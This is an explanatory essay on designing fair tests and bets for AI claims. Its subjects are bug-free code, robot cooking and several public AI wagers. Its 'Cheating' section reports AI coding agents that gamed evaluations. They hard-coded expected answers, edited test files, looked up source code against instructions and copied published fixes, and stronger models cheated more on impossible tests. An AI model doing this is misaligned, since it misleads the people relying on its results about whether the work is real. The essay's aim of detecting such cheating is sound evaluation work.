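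The claim about bug-free code concerns the top row. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works, since a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Conversely, if 50 tests check the same feature, one small bug can make all 50 fail. Partly for this reason, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, includes controls against duplicated tests.

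It can also be unclear which model did the work. Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with two other Claude models available for tasks it refused. On another of the company's tests, SRE Bench, those models helped with 74 percent of the tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.9 to 10.7 percent.

Even a full solution to a ProgramBench task differs from what Marcus described. Among the solutions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests in May, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, so a system can solve a task with far fewer than 10,000 lines. It also has to reproduce the original's bugs, because the tests treat whatever the original does as correct. The originals are public, so a model may have memorized their code. When the models had to use a different language from the original's, the scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell but those of the three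 GPT models rose, so the role of memorization is unclear.

### Code that passes its tests but that nobody would accept

*ProgramBench*'s lead author, John Yang, told Snorkel AI that a model might score 80 percent by putting everything into single Python files, and that people could reasonably ask for more. Someone has to maintain the hall's booking program for years, and messy code makes later bugs more likely.

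In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects checked how often they would accept AI-written code that passes its tests. They reviewed 296 AI patches (small changes that fix a bug or add a feature) without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them this time. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68 percent. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the systems' scores on the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches were just badly written, while others didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

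This study is only modest evidence about large programs. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and the AI systems couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as programmers normally do. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The best score on the same tests had reached 97 percent by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That score doesn't show whether maintainers would now accept more of the patches.

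Some newer models have shown a similar gap. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 46.5 percent of a set of harder tasks on a basic measure, but 29.1 percent when the quality of the design also counted. GPT-5.5 did better than Fable 5 on the basic measure, with 56.8 percent, but fell to 15.9 percent when design counted. More recently, Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on the stricter measure, with 39.3 percent. Poor design is not a bug, so these lower scores don't count directly against the claim, but the two sides should agree beforehand that they are judging only bugs.

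### Systems that can't check their own work

Someone who builds new software also has to find out whether it works, and AI systems are noticeably worse at this than at writing the code. Egashira and colleagues gave AI agents the specifications of 165 programs from ProgramBench and asked for a complete set of tests for each. They then ran the tests on an average of 74 copies of each program, each copy with one planted fault.

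Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5 percent of the faults. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1 percent, and the other four models' tests each caught less than 40 percent. Yet when Opus 5 wrote the programs itself from the same specifications, its code passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests, so it seems to have understood what the programs should do.

One of the programs searches files for patterns and must accept several files at once. A faulty copy ignored the second file. Opus 5 had written a test with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tested the feature with only one file and missed it. Letting Sol try out the original program raised its score only slightly, from 37.7 to 38.1 percent.

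The planted faults may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make. Human testers also miss faults, so without a score for them it's hard to say how bad 55.5 percent is. But the result suggests that an AI system's report that its program passed all its own tests is weak evidence that the program has no bugs.

The agents that wrote the C compiler could check their work against a detailed published standard, large collections of existing tests and several good compilers, which other people had spent decades producing. Their compiler passed about 99 percent of the tests in most of those collections. Even so, Carlini found that new features often broke old ones, and the compiler still needed an established one, GCC, for a small step in starting Linux on a PC. Marcus's claim is about people like the hall's manager, who can't supply comparable standards, tests or existing programs, so the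 C compiler doesn't test his claim directly.

### Cheating

An AI agent can also pass tests without writing a correct program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by storing the expected answers in their programs or editing the test files. An AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests did little to improve detection.

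Looking up the solution is often the easiest way to cheat. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with four models that had internet access and were told not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a majority of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of the tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original program's source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks, so the researchers ran the main test without internet access instead of relying on cheating detection.

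Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57 percent of them, the model found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9 percent, it found the fix in the project's saved history, which can happen without internet access. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from its scores after agents copied fixes from newer releases of software libraries.

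NIST describes an experiment in which researchers gave models tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Even a much lower rate would matter in a test with many programs. For example, a system that cheated on 4.1 percent of programs would more likely than not cheat at least once in 20 programs.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

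Suppose two teams search the booking program separately. One finds 30 bugs, and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first team also found. Together they have found 38 different bugs.

The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 bugs, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the bugs in the program, then its 20 bugs are 40 percent of the total, and the total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

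About 12 bugs therefore remain unfound. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many of them turn up in the next.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and the usual 95 percent range runs from no remaining bugs to about 23. The method also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, which is never quite true. If ten of the bugs are so obvious that any team would find them, then the teams found 20 and 10 of the less obvious bugs, with only two in common, which suggests there are 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 of those. The program would then have 110 bugs, including 72 that neither team found.

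Egashira and colleagues knew that *TestSuiteBench* contained 12,130 planted faults, so their results can be used to check the capture-recapture method. Opus 5's tests caught 6,584 of the faults. Sol's caught roughly 4,500, of which at most 550 had escaped Opus 5. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 7,500 or less, far below the real number, because the two models mostly missed the same faults. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum and to choose teams that work in different ways.

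### Three readings of "bug-free"

If "bug-free" means that a program has no bugs at all, testing can settle a bet only in the sceptic's favour, by finding a bug. Hardly any human-written program of 10,000 lines would meet that standard. In *Code Complete*, a handbook for programmers, Steve McConnell puts the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code, or 150 to 500 in a program of that size.

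A more practical reading of "without bugs" is that paid testers look for bugs and find none. This test gives a result on a fixed date, and either side can win. But the result depends on how hard the testers look, so the terms have to include a budget, and the sceptic should help choose the testers.

Manifold Markets' *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the original wording silly and untestable, and will accept a program with no more bugs than a human's. Weighing many small bugs against a few serious ones will be a matter of personal judgement. The system may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit several versions, as a hired consultant might, and it only has to handle typical projects, not specialised ones. At one point traders put the chance of success at 80 percent. Human programs of this length usually have plenty of bugs, so this standard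 is much easier to meet than the one Marcus set, though it's arguably more useful to someone deciding whom to hire.

Marcus's list also rules out gluing together code from existing libraries. The market's creator ignores this clause, wondering whether it would require 10,000 lines of assembly, the low-level code that processors run almost directly, and lets a system use libraries as much as human programmers normally do. That seems sensible, because programmers avoid writing their own calendar arithmetic for a booking program when they can. But the clause would stop someone from downloading a complete booking system, changing the colours and presenting the result as a 10,000-line program. The two sides could allow the libraries that a human programmer used for the same job, but forbid any that does the main part of it.

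If the test sets a minimum length, the system can reach it by padding. It is better to choose jobs that took human programmers more than 10,000 lines, and to accept a shorter program if it does everything the customer asked for. A sceptic who insists on the literal wording can ask for a separate count of the programs that exceed 10,000 lines.

### A protocol for 20 programs

The following test covers both the paid search and the comparison with people.

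1. The two sides freeze the system and draw 20 programs by lot from a list of programs that companies and public bodies paid for but never published. Each has 10,000 to 20,000 lines and dates from before 2022, so that AI is unlikely to have helped write it. The owners hand over the first version they received, with whatever bugs it had at the time.

2. For each program, a user who can't program describes in ordinary language what it should do, working from the original requirements. The system can put questions to this person for a week. An independent engineer writes down all the answers, and this record, with the description, is the specification.

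3. The system has two weeks and $20,000 of computing per program. It works offline, with saved copies of the manuals and of the libraries that the original used. Nobody may correct its code by hand. The engineer reads the logs for signs of cheating, and a program that involved cheating counts as a failure.

4. The engineer plants ten faults in the system's program and ten in the human one. Two teams of testers then search both programs for 40 hours each, without knowing who wrote which and without talking to each other. Each team includes people and uses a different AI model. Testers earn a bonus for every confirmed bug.

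5. If the two teams together miss more than two of the ten planted faults in a program, a third team searches it as well. Planted faults don't count as bugs. They matter most when the teams find nothing else, since capture-recapture then gives no estimate at all.

6. A bug report must name the requirement and list the steps that reproduce the failure. Three programmers decide by majority whether it is a bug. If the specification doesn't settle what should have happened, and competent programmers could reasonably differ, it isn't one. A bug is serious if it loses data, gets an amount of money wrong, lets a stranger in or stops someone from completing a main task. The human version answers only for requirements that its programmers also had.

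7. For the paid-search reading, the system passes on a program if the testers confirm no bugs in it, and passes the test if it does so on at least 18 of the 20.

8. For the Manifold reading, the two sides add up the bugs in all 20 programs. The system passes if its programs have no more serious bugs than the human ones and no more bugs overall.

Testing the Manifold reading requires comparing totals, because a system exactly as good as the human programmers would match or beat them on only a little over half of the programs. If it had to do so on 18 of the 20, it would almost certainly fail.

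At $100 an hour the testers would cost $320,000, and the computing could cost another $400,000, which is more than most bets are worth. A test with five programs would cost about $180,000, but passing all five would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the system fails on no more than 45 percent of such programs.

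## Testing whether a robot can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen

Testers can run a program thousands of times overnight, but every test of a cooking robot requires a real kitchen, fresh ingredients and someone to eat the food. Few people can run many trials, so the terms of the test have to make each trial informative. The Metaculus question described earlier, with its 20 dishes and three kitchens, has the most detailed public terms for the cooking claim.

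### The Metaculus criteria

The question resolves yes if someone gives a "public and credible demonstration" of such a robot before 1 January 2030. Manifold reproduces the full criteria.

| Clause | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At least three ordinary kitchens that the robot didn't see in training | A robot that works only in its maker's test kitchen | Who picks the kitchens, and whether three identical new flats count |
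| At least 20 non-trivial dishes | One well-practised dish | Whether that means 20 in total or 20 in each kitchen, and who picks them |
| Recipes from an ordinary cookbook, with three or more ingredients and more work than putting them on a plate and microwaving them | Bread with microwaved chicken | Twenty chopped salads |
| A failure rate of at most 1 percent, where a failure is anything that prevents "the intended edible and familiar dish" | Burnt or unfinished food | Bland food, mess and danger |
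| At most a week to learn where things are and how to use them | Months of practice in the same kitchen | Whether the robot may rehearse the 20 dishes that week |
| At most 130 percent of a professional cook's average time | A stew that takes all day | Whether clearing up counts |
| Metaculus administrators use their discretion | Endless argument | Whatever the other clauses don't settle |

None of the clauses mentions human help. Edwards reports that a remote human operator guided the AI when Tau Robotics' humanoid made a burger for the company's founder. The burger has enough ingredients and involves real cooking, but an administrator could reject such a dinner because the question is about an AI, or accept it because a robot did the cooking. Some products may come with this kind of help. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that buyers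 of 1X's NEO robot can book a remote expert to supervise it during difficult tasks.

If a robot drops an egg, wipes the floor and cracks another, it can still make the dish and pass the test. That seems right, because human cooks drop eggs too. But a robot that ruins three chickens before it roasts the fourth also passes. A limit on ingredients, such as twice what the recipe needs, would solve this by letting the robot recover from one mistake but not several.

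An unsalted stew is edible and familiar, so it also counts as a success. Tasters would have to judge whether a competent cook would serve it, but the criteria don't require tasters.

The most serious omission from these terms is safety. A robot could carry a knife blade-first past the householder and leave the gas on, and still count as having cooked without a failure if the stew was good.

The time limit seems too strict and the week of learning too generous. If a professional needs 30 minutes for a dish, the robot gets 39, and plenty of competent home cooks would take longer than that. The stated purpose of the limit is to keep food from arriving cold or stale, which a taster could check directly. After a week of rehearsals, the kitchen is no longer unfamiliar, whereas a guest can usually cook in a friend's kitchen after opening a few cupboards.

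### Intelligence or hardware

Marcus and Brundage left cooking out of their bet partly because it depends on hardware. A robot may ruin an omelette because it doesn't know when eggs are set, because its software can't control its wrist finely enough, or because its gripper can't hold a spatula. Only the last is a hardware problem, but people watching the robot fail may not be able to tell which problem caused the failure.

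*RoboCasa365* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated kitchens, lists failures with a mix of causes. The robot often tried to light the wrong burner when searing meat, which looks like a bad decision. When steaming food, it sometimes dropped the bowl just before reaching the microwave, which looks like poor control. It could usually pick up a pan but could not reliably tip the contents onto a plate.

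One way to separate the causes is to replace one part of the system at a time and cook the same dish again.

| Who decides what to do | Whose hands do it | What a good dinner would show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The robot's, under the AI's control | The claim itself |
| A person, in spoken steps | The robot's, under the AI's control | The AI can control the robot well enough |
| A person | The robot's, under remote control | The robot's body is good enough |
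| The AI, in spoken steps | Those of a person who can't cook | The AI knows how to cook and can follow what is happening |
| A cookbook | Those of a person who can't cook | The person didn't need the AI |

Researchers have already tried the second and third arrangements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its robot training data contained no examples of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and telling the robot to do it would not have worked. But when a person gave instructions one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer", the robot could load the potato. It could control its arms well enough but lacked a plan. The researchers then used the spoken instructions to train a second model to take the person's place, and the robot did about as well.

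They also had ten experienced operators try to fold a shirt by remotely controlling a two-armed industrial robot, which none of them had used for that task before. The operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, and the AI, which had also never practiced folding with that robot, succeeded 80 percent of the time. The AI's failures may therefore have been due as much to the robot as to the AI, though the operators might have improved with practice.

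Better AI alone can also make a big difference. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* on Anthropic's attempts to have its general-purpose models control a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of them in under ten minutes, which Anthropic attributes to general progress rather than work on robotics. But the models didn't have to control fingers, which cooking relies on heavily.

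Planning can be tested separately from the ability to handle objects. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026), an AI planner works through seven simulated household tasks by choosing from twelve ready-made skills. None of the tasks is cooking, and the closest are delivering a meal and setting a table for guests.

Having the AI tell a person what to do would be an easier way to test whether it knows how to cook, but a sceptic can fairly object that this changes the claim. Marcus wrote about a competent cook, and an AI that only gives instructions is more like a cookbook that answers questions. The person would also use their own knowledge and senses to find the right knob when told to "turn on the heat", and to notice the smell of burning before the AI asks about it. A head chef may run a kitchen without touching a pan, but people trust head chefs to cook because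 they have done it. It seems best to settle the claim only with the robot, and to use the test with a person to find out why a robot failed.

### Demonstrations and counted trials

Most news about cooking robots comes from demonstrations rather than trials that count every attempt. Shen and Du report that a robot in Wuhan heated chicken in a model apartment in under eight minutes. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) repeats a company's statement that its robot can chop vegetables. Neither report gives the number of attempts, so we can't estimate a success rate from either.

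The best-counted robot trials in strangers' homes tested chores other than cooking. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area on tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, and that the evaluation was blind. A version without Figure's pretraining on human behaviour had a 9 percent success rate.

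Figure's rules were strict, according to Tencent's technology news service (*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*). The robot got no credit unless it put away all 13 to 15 toys. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the model in every home, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. A cooking test could use all of these rules, but the robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, and a cook can't practise every recipe.

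Robots can be much more reliable at a single narrow task. The start-up Sunday reported that its ACT-2 model succeeded at folding clothes 99.1 percent of the time, with 778 successful folds, which implies about seven failures. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent, so even this record would not establish the 1 percent failure rate that Metaculus asks for. Clark reports that the same model was still learning to prepare coffee.

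In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, where it didn't always succeed on the first try. Ai and colleagues later tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, giving it 14 sequences of three to six instructions. Most of the work was tidying and wiping up spills. The model can also peel vegetables, slice a zucchini and make espresso, but it had trained on those tasks. It often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new ones. Ai and colleagues say they can't always tell which tasks are new because there is so much training data.

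*RoboArena* (2025) takes the choice of tests away from the company. Evaluators picked their own tasks and settings and compared two robot-control models in each, without knowing which was which. They made 612 such comparisons at seven universities and research institutions, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer system of this kind. The resulting ranking was closer to that of a much more exhaustive test than rankings from a fixed set of tasks at one site were. However, all the evaluators used the same type of robot arm, and a ranking alone can't settle whether a robot can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The blinding and the outside evaluators are still worth copying.

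Simulations allow far more trials. Stanford University's BEHAVIOR-1K covers 1,000 household activities, which its makers chose after surveying people about what they would like a robot to do. RoboCasa365 concentrates on kitchens, and the table shows how often two recent systems succeeded at some of its tasks. *ZimaBlue* had 50 attempts at each task, while the benchmark's maintainer gave the other system 30.

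| Simulated task | *ZimaBlue* (2026) | *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the microwave | 80% | 40% |
| Turn off the stove | 46% | 13% |
| Set up a mug for coffee | 44% | 17% |
| Get toasted bread | 28% | 0% |
| Garnish a pancake | 20% | – |
| Sear meat | 16% | – |

*ZimaBlue* averaged 78.1 percent on the single-step tasks, and its low scores for searing and garnishing show how errors compound. If a dish took ten steps, each with a 78.1 percent chance of success and no second tries, the robot would finish about 8 percent of its dishes. If a dish took 30 steps, the robot would have to succeed at 99.97 percent of them to spoil no more than one dish in 100. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can reach that target with a lower success rate per step, so recovering from errors may matter more than avoiding them.

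Nobody can taste a simulated steak, so these scores are evidence about the steps of cooking but not about the food.

### How human cooks qualify

Examiners have long judged trainee cooks on a few hours' work. As part of the final examination in Germany, candidates plan and cook a three-course menu from a set basket of ingredients. The American Culinary Federation, which certifies cooks in the United States, also sets a timed cooking test. Its examiners mark hygiene and safety, organisation and technique as well as taste, and a candidate needs 75 percent to pass.

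A few dishes are enough to examine a human cook because people who have some cooking skills tend to have others. Someone who can bone a chicken, make a sauce and time three courses can almost certainly boil rice and find the saucepans in someone else's kitchen. A robot may have learned only those three courses, so the examinations are a good model for how to mark a robot's cooking, but not for how many dishes or kitchens to test.

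Their marking should change to make safety a condition of passing, instead of a source of points, for a machine that will work near children. If all the marks go into one total, excellent food can make up for careless knife work.

### A protocol for 30 kitchens

The two people who earlier agreed on 30 kitchens, 90 minutes and 27 good meals can now fill in the rest.

1. They freeze the robot and its software. Then an outsider draws 30 home kitchens by lot from a city's rental listings, with a list of reserves. The builders learn each address only on the day they arrive. A kitchen drops out if it lacks a working stove, fridge or sink.

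2. The robot has one day to explore each kitchen. It may open cupboards and try the appliances, but it doesn't yet know what it will cook.

3. The sceptic stocks the pantry from an ordinary supermarket. The stock must cover at least five recipes from a cookbook that both sides accept, each with a stated time of 45 minutes or less, and must include twice the amount each recipe needs. The sceptic may add things the recipes don't need, such as a rotten onion or sugar in a jar like the one for salt. On the second day, the outsider draws one of the five recipes.

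4. The robot and a person who regularly cooks at home each make the dish in that kitchen, one for lunch and one for dinner, in an order drawn by lot. Each has 90 minutes. The person hasn't been in the kitchen before and also gets time to look around.

5. A referee watches the robot and records everything it sends and receives. If the AI runs on distant computers, a second observer sits with the company's staff to make sure that nobody there is steering. The robot may ask the householder where things are, but not how to cook. Any other help makes the dish a failure, and the referee logs what the helper did and for how long.

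6. A safety officer whom both sides trust can stop the robot at any time, and a stop counts as a failure. The two sides agree on the reasons beforehand, such as a blade pointing at someone, a flame near a cloth or raw chicken on the salad board. They can review the video afterwards if one of them thinks the officer was too quick. The officer also checks the temperature of any meat before anyone eats it.

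7. Three tasters wait where they can't see or hear the kitchen. The referee serves both meals on identical plates. The tasters say whether each is the intended dish and whether they would be content to get it at a friend's house. A meal passes if at least two of them say yes to both questions. If the person's meal fails, the trial doesn't count, whatever the robot did, and the next kitchen on the reserve list replaces it.

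8. The robot passes the test if it succeeds in at least 27 of the 30 kitchens. This result wouldn't satisfy Metaculus unless all 30 dinners were good.

After a failure, the two sides can keep the kitchen for another day to find out whether the hardware was to blame. The extra tests don't change the score. The AI first tries the dish again, because the failure may have been bad luck. Then an experienced operator cooks it by controlling the same robot remotely, and finally the AI talks a non-cook through it. If the operator fails as well, the robot's body or the remote controls are probably at fault. If the operator succeeds but the non-cook's dinner is bad, the AI probably lacks the knowledge to cook the dish.

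### What the test would cost

These are rough estimates for one kitchen, without the extra day.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rent for two nights | $500 |
| Groceries | $100 |
| Human cook, four hours at $40 | $160 |
| Three tasters, two hours each at $25 | $150 |
| Referee and safety officer, ten hours each at $50 | $1,000 |
| Moving the robot, with a technician | $500 |
| Cleaning and breakages | $200 |
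| Total | $2,610 |

Testing one robot in thirty kitchens would cost about $78,000 and take two months. That excludes the cost of the observer at the company and of the robot (Salvador gives the early-access price of a NEO as $20,000). Allowing the week of learning that Metaculus permits would add $45,000 in rent and lengthen the test to eight months, which is another reason to allow only a day.

Showing that the robot's failure rate is below 1 percent would require testing it in 299 kitchens, which would cost about $780,000. Cooking more dishes in fewer kitchens would be no substitute.

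A bad robot costs less to test, because the two sides can stop after its fourth failure. A robot that succeeded at 56 percent of dinners, the rate at which Figure's robots completed their chores, would reach its fourth failure after about nine kitchens on average, at a cost of roughly $24,000.

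## Bets and forecasting questions with terms fixed in advance

Few people will spend $78,000 to settle an argument about cooking, but a bet costs almost nothing to write, so people who disagree about AI have often made bets or used questions on forecasting sites instead. Of four well-documented bets, two have produced a result, one runs until the end of 2027, and one runs until the end of 2029.

### Five pictures

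In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly. Models at the time drew the requested objects but combined them incorrectly. For example, a model asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would take an internal model of the world, which these systems lacked.

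Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, Scott Alexander and his opponent would give the best available model five prompts, such as one for a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

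With ten attempts per prompt, a model that drew a scene correctly only 7 percent of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding at it. The bet therefore tested whether a model could do the task at all, rather than reliably. The limit of ten still mattered, because one Google model drew two of the scenes within it and a third only on its 11th image.

Alexander claimed victory after three months in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen model would not draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted three scenes as correct, including one of a robot farmer identifiable mainly by its small hat. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen's data-labelling company, Surge AI, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Most accepted the picture of a cat in a top hat, but they split evenly over the llama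 picture, and none saw a farmer in the robot picture. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

| Date of images | Model | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 (a reader), 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 (Alexander) |

The result in the second row surprised forecasters. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. But the outcome depended on how strictly he graded as well as on the progress of AI. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen complained that most of the basketballs in one scene looked more orange than red. Graders disagreed about Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition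 image bet with Imagen 3* rejected only the raven scene, while Alexander also thought that the fox had no lipstick.

By June 2025, ChatGPT 4o had gotten all five scenes right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Strict and lenient graders now reached the same verdict because the model had improved so much, not because the terms had become any clearer since 2022.

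### A claim borrowed from a contest

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, used an existing test for their bet, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest for school students with six problems and a published minimum score for each medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

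Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky gave it a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI did, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, a gain of only about 10 percent. Christiano later softened this, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

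Using an existing contest settled who would write the problems and how to mark them, but not the deadline for the AI. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model solving the 2024 problems would still count. One thought this would settle the bet "at least in spirit", but another replied that the model had to exist before the contest. Christiano told the traders that only the 2025 contest would now count.

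Christiano also posted a long list of clarifications. The AI could write many proofs but had to submit one per problem, with no partial credit, and it had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. "Built before" the contest meant that the software was written, the computers existed and someone had chosen the settings. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report the best. If it didn't disclose the running time of a system that seemed to need a lot of computing, he would assume that it had taken too long. The contest already had detailed rules, but they were written for teenagers, so they didn't need to cover multiple copies of a contestant.

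In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the contestants' rules. The result appears to meet Christiano's terms, but the two versions of the date caused some confusion. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet count but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording.

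Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had managed. An AI could therefore win gold that year without showing any new ability. Christiano had foreseen something like this. He gave AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem but a higher chance of winning gold, because in an easy year a program could win a medal on problems that suit machines.

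### Rules for a Turing test

The bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is the oldest of the four and has the most elaborate terms. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the loser's money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

Turing left most of the details open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills them in:

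- Kurzweil and Kapor each take or fill one place on a committee and jointly choose a third member with a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses.
- The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.
- Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three foils for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may invent a life story.
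- The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The foils may not use machine intelligence, even on an outside computer. This precaution was unusual in 2002 but is now essential, because a foil could easily paste in a chatbot's replies.

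But the rules don't specify how many rounds of interviews and votes the computer has to pass, and a session has at least three. If the computer is so good that the judges rank the four candidates at random, it meets the ranking requirement in 56 percent of rounds. Its chance over three rounds is 92 percent if one success is enough, but only 18 percent if it has to succeed in all three. The committee can set the number when it writes the detailed procedure, preferably before it sees a computer that might pass.

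The terms of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet let them change a rule by agreement, but only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. If either of them is unavailable, the committee decides.

So far neither bettor has tried to claim an early win on a weak case. After Eugene Goostman's success in 2014, Kurzweil published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on Metaculus later put the chance of a pass at 85 percent on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

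### Eight tasks out of ten

The bet between Marcus and Brundage covers far more than the other three. Its ten tasks include those about films, novels, code and proofs, as well as writing accurate obituaries, mastering almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The last three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, so he can still win if it fails at two of the last three, but not if it fails at all three.

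If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. At those odds Brundage needs to be about 91 percent sure of winning to break even. Marcus and Brundage add that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's from them. (Both will donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner really decides where all $22,000 goes.)

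In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96 percent chance that before 2030 AI would manage at least three of Marcus's five tasks from 2022. They expected Marcus to be wrong about the 2022 tasks but to win the bet with Brundage, which had a nearer deadline and much harder tasks.

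A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the bet, with "broad discretion" and months to deliberate if needed. The panel will judge whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for which the two suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A finished product is not necessarily required. This stops Marcus from winning just because nobody tried a task with no commercial value, but it also means the judges may have to rule on something nobody has done.

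*Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster scores her own predictions about AI-made films, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction has come true. Several products seemed to offer exactly what she had described, and one AI model's first answer was that her prediction was correct. But when she asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

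The terms rule out using ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks. They allow some tailoring, but not a system built entirely for one task. They don't specify how many separate systems are allowed or how much tailoring is too much.

A reader pointed out that the terms don't cover repeatability either, so a single legal brief without an invented case might count. Another asked how a machine should handle an ambiguous film such as *No Country for Old Men*, whose viewers disagree about whether the killer murders the hero's wife. In the comments on his post with Brundage, Marcus replied that a great answer would be that it is hard to say, with considerations on each side. He isn't one of the judges, though, and they don't have to agree with him.

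The two men have revised the task about proofs more than any other. It originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's setup and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Published proofs rely on earlier theorems, and a proof-checking program needs those in formal form too. A ten-page paper can therefore require converting hundreds of pages of other people's work.

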